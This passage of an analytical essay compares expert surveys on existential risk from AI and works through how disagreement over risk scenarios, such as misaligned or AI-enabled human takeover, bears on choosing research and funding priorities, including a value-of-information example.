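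Later evidence for this bias is reasonably good. According to the peer-review platform Peer Community In, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several older experiments on it with 603 American participants. Their results, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, support the existence of the bias but suggest that it depends more on context than they had expected.

In the 2020 survey, an equal split would have given each option 16.7%, and the means for the named scenarios were all within two points of that. If the list had split misuse into terrorism and permanent dictatorship, the two together might well have received more than misuse did alone. So the near-tie may partly reflect how the list divided the scenarios. Any bias towards an equal split can't have been overwhelming, since half of the respondents gave two or more scenarios 5% or less. But because this bias pulls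 everyone towards the same numbers, respondents may have disagreed more than the survey measured.

Riché thought that respondents' uncertainty was no reason to discard the results unless better information was available. This is fair, but the answers are still only weak evidence about which scenarios deserve attention, and the difference between 10% and 12.5% is too small to support any conclusion.

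### A larger study in 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 types of AI risk. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years.

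The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power.

The Delphi study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the 2020 survey, so these percentages are not directly comparable with that survey's median risk level of 5% over fifty years. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths (about one in every 8,000 people alive today), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would count, although humanity would recover from it.

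Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference may be due to who took part, since domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The Delphi study's ranking of the risks doesn't carry over to existential risk either. False information was among its five most severe risks, and it's easy to see how that could cost $100 billion, but much harder to see how it could end humanity. We also can't convert the percentages into shares of a single catastrophe, like those in the 2020 survey, because the experts judged each risk separately and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

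The experts disagreed about which risks concerned them most. Each could choose up to three, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. The ranking also depended on the question, since overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity.

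Estimates of the typical harm clustered around "substantial", but estimates of how likely a catastrophe was varied widely. The experts disagreed more about risks with no track record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

Unlike the 2020 respondents, these experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers, and they still disagreed. This makes it less likely that the 2020 disagreement came mainly from people not having heard each other's arguments. However, the later questionnaires already contained each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

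## What does the disagreement imply for choosing what to work on?

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk has to decide whether to work on AI at all and, if so, on what. The risk level mostly bears on the first decision. A person who thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of ruining the future might do more good by preparing for pandemics, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% probably wouldn't. (A high risk level isn't enough by itself, since the work also has to make a difference.)

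The second decision depends on how the risk divides among the scenarios. Suppose war accounts for 20% of the risk from AI and misuse for 10%, and a project on either one would remove a tenth of its share. The war project would remove 2% of the total risk and the misuse project 1%. The war project is better by a factor of two whether the total risk is 5% or 50%, because both reductions are proportional to the total.

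The cancelling is only approximate when the risk is very high. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ruining the future, the total risk is 75%. Eliminating one lowers it to 50%, a reduction of only a third, even if each danger is equally likely to happen first. With two dangers of 5% each, eliminating one removes nearly half the risk.

### Is the work worth doing?

One question in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey bears directly on the first decision. Respondents estimated how high the risk would be if the longtermist, effective altruist and rationalist communities put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. The median estimate was 25% and the mean 32%, compared with 10% and 23% for the world as it is.

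So respondents thought, on average, that future work by these communities would lower the risk by about 9 percentage points. The means are a better guide here than the medians, which differ by 15 points. If the same people answered both questions, the gap between the means is the average reduction they expected, while the gap between the medians may not match what anyone expected. Astral Codex Ten described the 25% as the risk without "a directed effort to prevent it", which is too broad because AI companies, governments and researchers outside the three communities all keep working in the hypothetical world.

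Nine points would be an enormous benefit. But many respondents were in effect judging their own work, and people who thought it useless would mostly have left the field or never joined. The figure also covers everything these communities will ever do, so it is weak evidence of the value of one more researcher. If, to use a made-up number, a thousand careers produced all nine points, the average career would lower the risk by 0.009 points. The next one would probably do less, since a field tends to do its most promising work first.

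Bensinger's Question 1 has a similar limitation. It asks how likely we are to lose much of the future's value because we didn't put in an enormous research effort, equivalent to two million years of work. The median answer of 20% suggests that respondents thought plenty of work remained, but it doesn't show how much of that work next year's recruits could do.

In the 2021 newsletter that summarised both surveys, Shah called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite them as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom. He saw the disagreement about scenarios as a further reason for doubt. If he is right, people deciding whether to work on AI should look at the arguments for the risk and mostly ignore the poll.

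The disagreement would not change what many people choose to work on. Even if someone cuts Bensinger's 20% to 2%, that chance of losing much of the future seems enough to justify a career. Shah's warning matters more to a funder comparing AI with another large risk, because a tenfold error could easily reverse the comparison.

### The case for studying the scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett saw a lot of value in developing the known scenarios in more detail and looking for new ones, because respondents disagreed and had low confidence in their own answers. Most of the known scenarios had received far less scrutiny than "Superintelligence", and most of the "other scenarios" that respondents described had no public write-up.

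The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if somebody studies a question first, so it depends on what people would do with the answer.

A funder can pay for Project X, which would remove a tenth of the risk from scenario 1, or Project Y, which would remove a tenth of the risk from scenario 2. Scenario 2 accounts for 12% of the total risk. Scenario 1 accounts for either 5% or 20%, which the funder considers equally likely.

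| Share of total risk removed | If scenario 1 has 5% | If scenario 1 has 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| Project Y | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The better project, once the funder knows | 1.2% | 2% | 1.6% |

A funder who has to choose now should pick X, which removes 1.25% of the risk on average. One who learns the answer first can switch to Y when scenario 1 turns out to be small, and removes 1.6% on average. If returns are linear, so that half the money does half the good, the funder breaks even by spending a share *s* of the budget on the study, where

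(1 − *s*) × 1.6 = 1.25, so *s* ≈ 22%.

The answer is therefore worth up to about 22% of the budget. A study that gives the right answer only three times in four is worth about 11%, and one that is right only 53% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder should choose X whatever the result.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a study worth paying for. If scenario 2 had 4% of the risk instead of 12%, X would be the better project in both cases, so the funder would gain nothing by finding out which was true. Some of the disagreement in the 2020 survey may likewise make no difference to which project is better.

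Clarke, Carlier and Schuett raised the most obvious objection to their own argument, which is that people had already tried to clarify these questions and still disagreed, so progress might be hard. They replied that there had been relatively little work of this kind and that plenty of easy gains remained. This was a reasonable reply in 2021, when most of the scenarios were still fairly new.

A later experiment on the risk level is less encouraging. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

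By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding can't have been the main obstacle to agreement. They found questions that will be answered by 2030, but the answer to one of the best should close only about 5% of the gap.

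I would expect scenario research to do somewhat better.

 

Rosenberg and colleagues picked their participants for their strong disagreement about the level of risk. Most respondents in the 2020 survey were unsure of their own answers about scenarios, so they should be easier to persuade than those participants.

The choice of question also matters. For *Conditional trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2023 experiment, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their probability of human extinction by 2100. On average, the interview questions due to be answered in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Even these questions may shift forecasts only a little, but a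 study of a carelessly chosen question could waste most of its money.

### Spreading effort, and choosing what works

A funder could also skip the study and spread money across the scenarios. If returns are linear, this never removes more risk than funding only the better project. An even split between X and Y removes 1.225% of the risk, slightly less than X alone.

Diminishing returns are a reason to split the budget. Suppose half the budget buys three quarters of either project's benefit. An even split then removes about 1.84% of the risk on average, and it beats spending everything on one project whether scenario 1 accounts for 5% of the risk or 20%. If those are the only options, the study has no value, because the funder should split the money evenly whatever it finds. If the budget could be divided more finely, the study would be worth a little, because the funder could put more money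 towards the larger scenario.

Work on "Superintelligence" plausibly has diminishing returns, since that scenario has had much more attention than the others. A field can cover all five scenarios even though one researcher can't usefully work on them all at once. This will happen to some extent without any plan if researchers disagree and each works on the scenario they find most likely.

People who distrust the probabilities may choose differently again. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, a range that a single number would not show. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, and recommends mathematical methods that keep the lower and upper bounds separate.

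A funder who knew only that scenario 1 accounted for between 5% and 20% of the risk couldn't calculate the 1.25% average for Project X. X might remove as little as 0.5% of the risk, while Y would certainly remove 1.2%, so a cautious funder might prefer Y.

All these calculations depend on the assumption that X and Y remove the same fraction of their scenarios, and the scenario survey contains no evidence on whether they do. If X removed a hundredth of scenario 1 instead of a tenth, Y would be better even if scenario 1 accounted for all of the other 88% of the risk. This is the most serious problem with using scenario credences to pick projects, because an unlikely catastrophe that is cheap to prevent can deserve more money than a likely one that nobody knows how to prevent.

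Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objects to people trading estimates of the risk level. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025), he would rather hear the minimum policy each person thinks would prevent extinction. Two researchers who both fear influence-seeking AI could give very different answers, such as better training methods and an international ban.

Some respondents in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* made a similar distinction. They gave Question 2 a much higher probability than Question 1 because they thought technical research could remedy only part of the danger.

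### What AI safety leaders wanted in 2026

A survey in February 2026 asked directly about priorities. The respondents were going to the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

The respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, partly because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent was mainly thinking of dangers like a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others doubted that disempowerment would always be a catastrophe, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

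The organisers then asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship, got the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, slightly in favour of less work.

The answers behind that average varied with when respondents expected AGI, meaning AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. A forecast about timing may therefore matter as much to these choices as the split between scenarios.

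Respondents could also name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. If everyone had picked three at random, it would have got about 21%. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often.

Leaders may still think technical research is important but believe it already gets a large share. One said their answers mainly reflected which issues seemed neglected. Another wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Neither reason depends much on how likely a scenario is.

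One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook that covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list had also included prominent memos in favour of more work on human takeover. Another critic worried less about who was invited than about averaging the views of a few real leaders with those of many other attendees.

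An organiser conceded that the event selected for concern about existential risk and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and the organiser thought many probably answered before reading the memos. The full data on this weren't available, so it's hard to say how much the memos raised the +0.78.

The first critic also thought that respondents had read "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have wanted everything to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another. The organiser's reply didn't address this. The ambiguity makes the −0.14 hard to interpret, since its sign depends on how many people assumed a fixed budget. The ranking is more reliable, because respondents could put human takeover above misaligned takeover under either reading, and the two scores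 are nearly a full point apart.

### Breaking a credence into parts

When two people give different totals, it helps to know which of their assumptions differ. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects, built a website for this purpose. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that users fill in a tree of probabilities, which the site combines with the formula

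P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A).

E is the catastrophe, and A is a kind of world, such as one where AI makes the catastrophe more likely. Suppose a user gives A an 80% probability, and E a 25% probability if A is true and 5% if it isn't. The total probability of E is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%. Raising the 25% by ten points would add eight points to the total, but raising the 5% by ten points would add only two. The site does this kind of sensitivity analysis automatically. It also compares two users and calculates how far each would move towards the other by accepting one of the other's answers.

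The tree avoids the overlap that was a problem in the 2020 survey, because the second post in the *We made a map of the doom debate* series requires the branches at each level to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. The branches distinguish between danger from one dominant AI system and danger from several. Cases with a dominant system are then divided by whether it understands and expects the catastrophe it causes.

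These branches are not much help to someone choosing between work on war and work on misaligned AI, because "single dominant AI" covers both a system that seizes control and one that hands a rogue state dangerous weapons. Readers also complained that the tree leaves out questions they thought more important, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will act. Herrington replied that any shared structure will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

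Building the tree did change the team's views. They had given little thought to powerful AI systems that have good goals but make a disastrous mistake, and came to think this significantly more likely. Another version of the tree was less successful. A participant recalls in *Are we locked into p doom* that one branch had only two parts, suitable human policy and sustained capacity for development. Both could reasonably count as already certain, so giving them probabilities was nearly meaningless.
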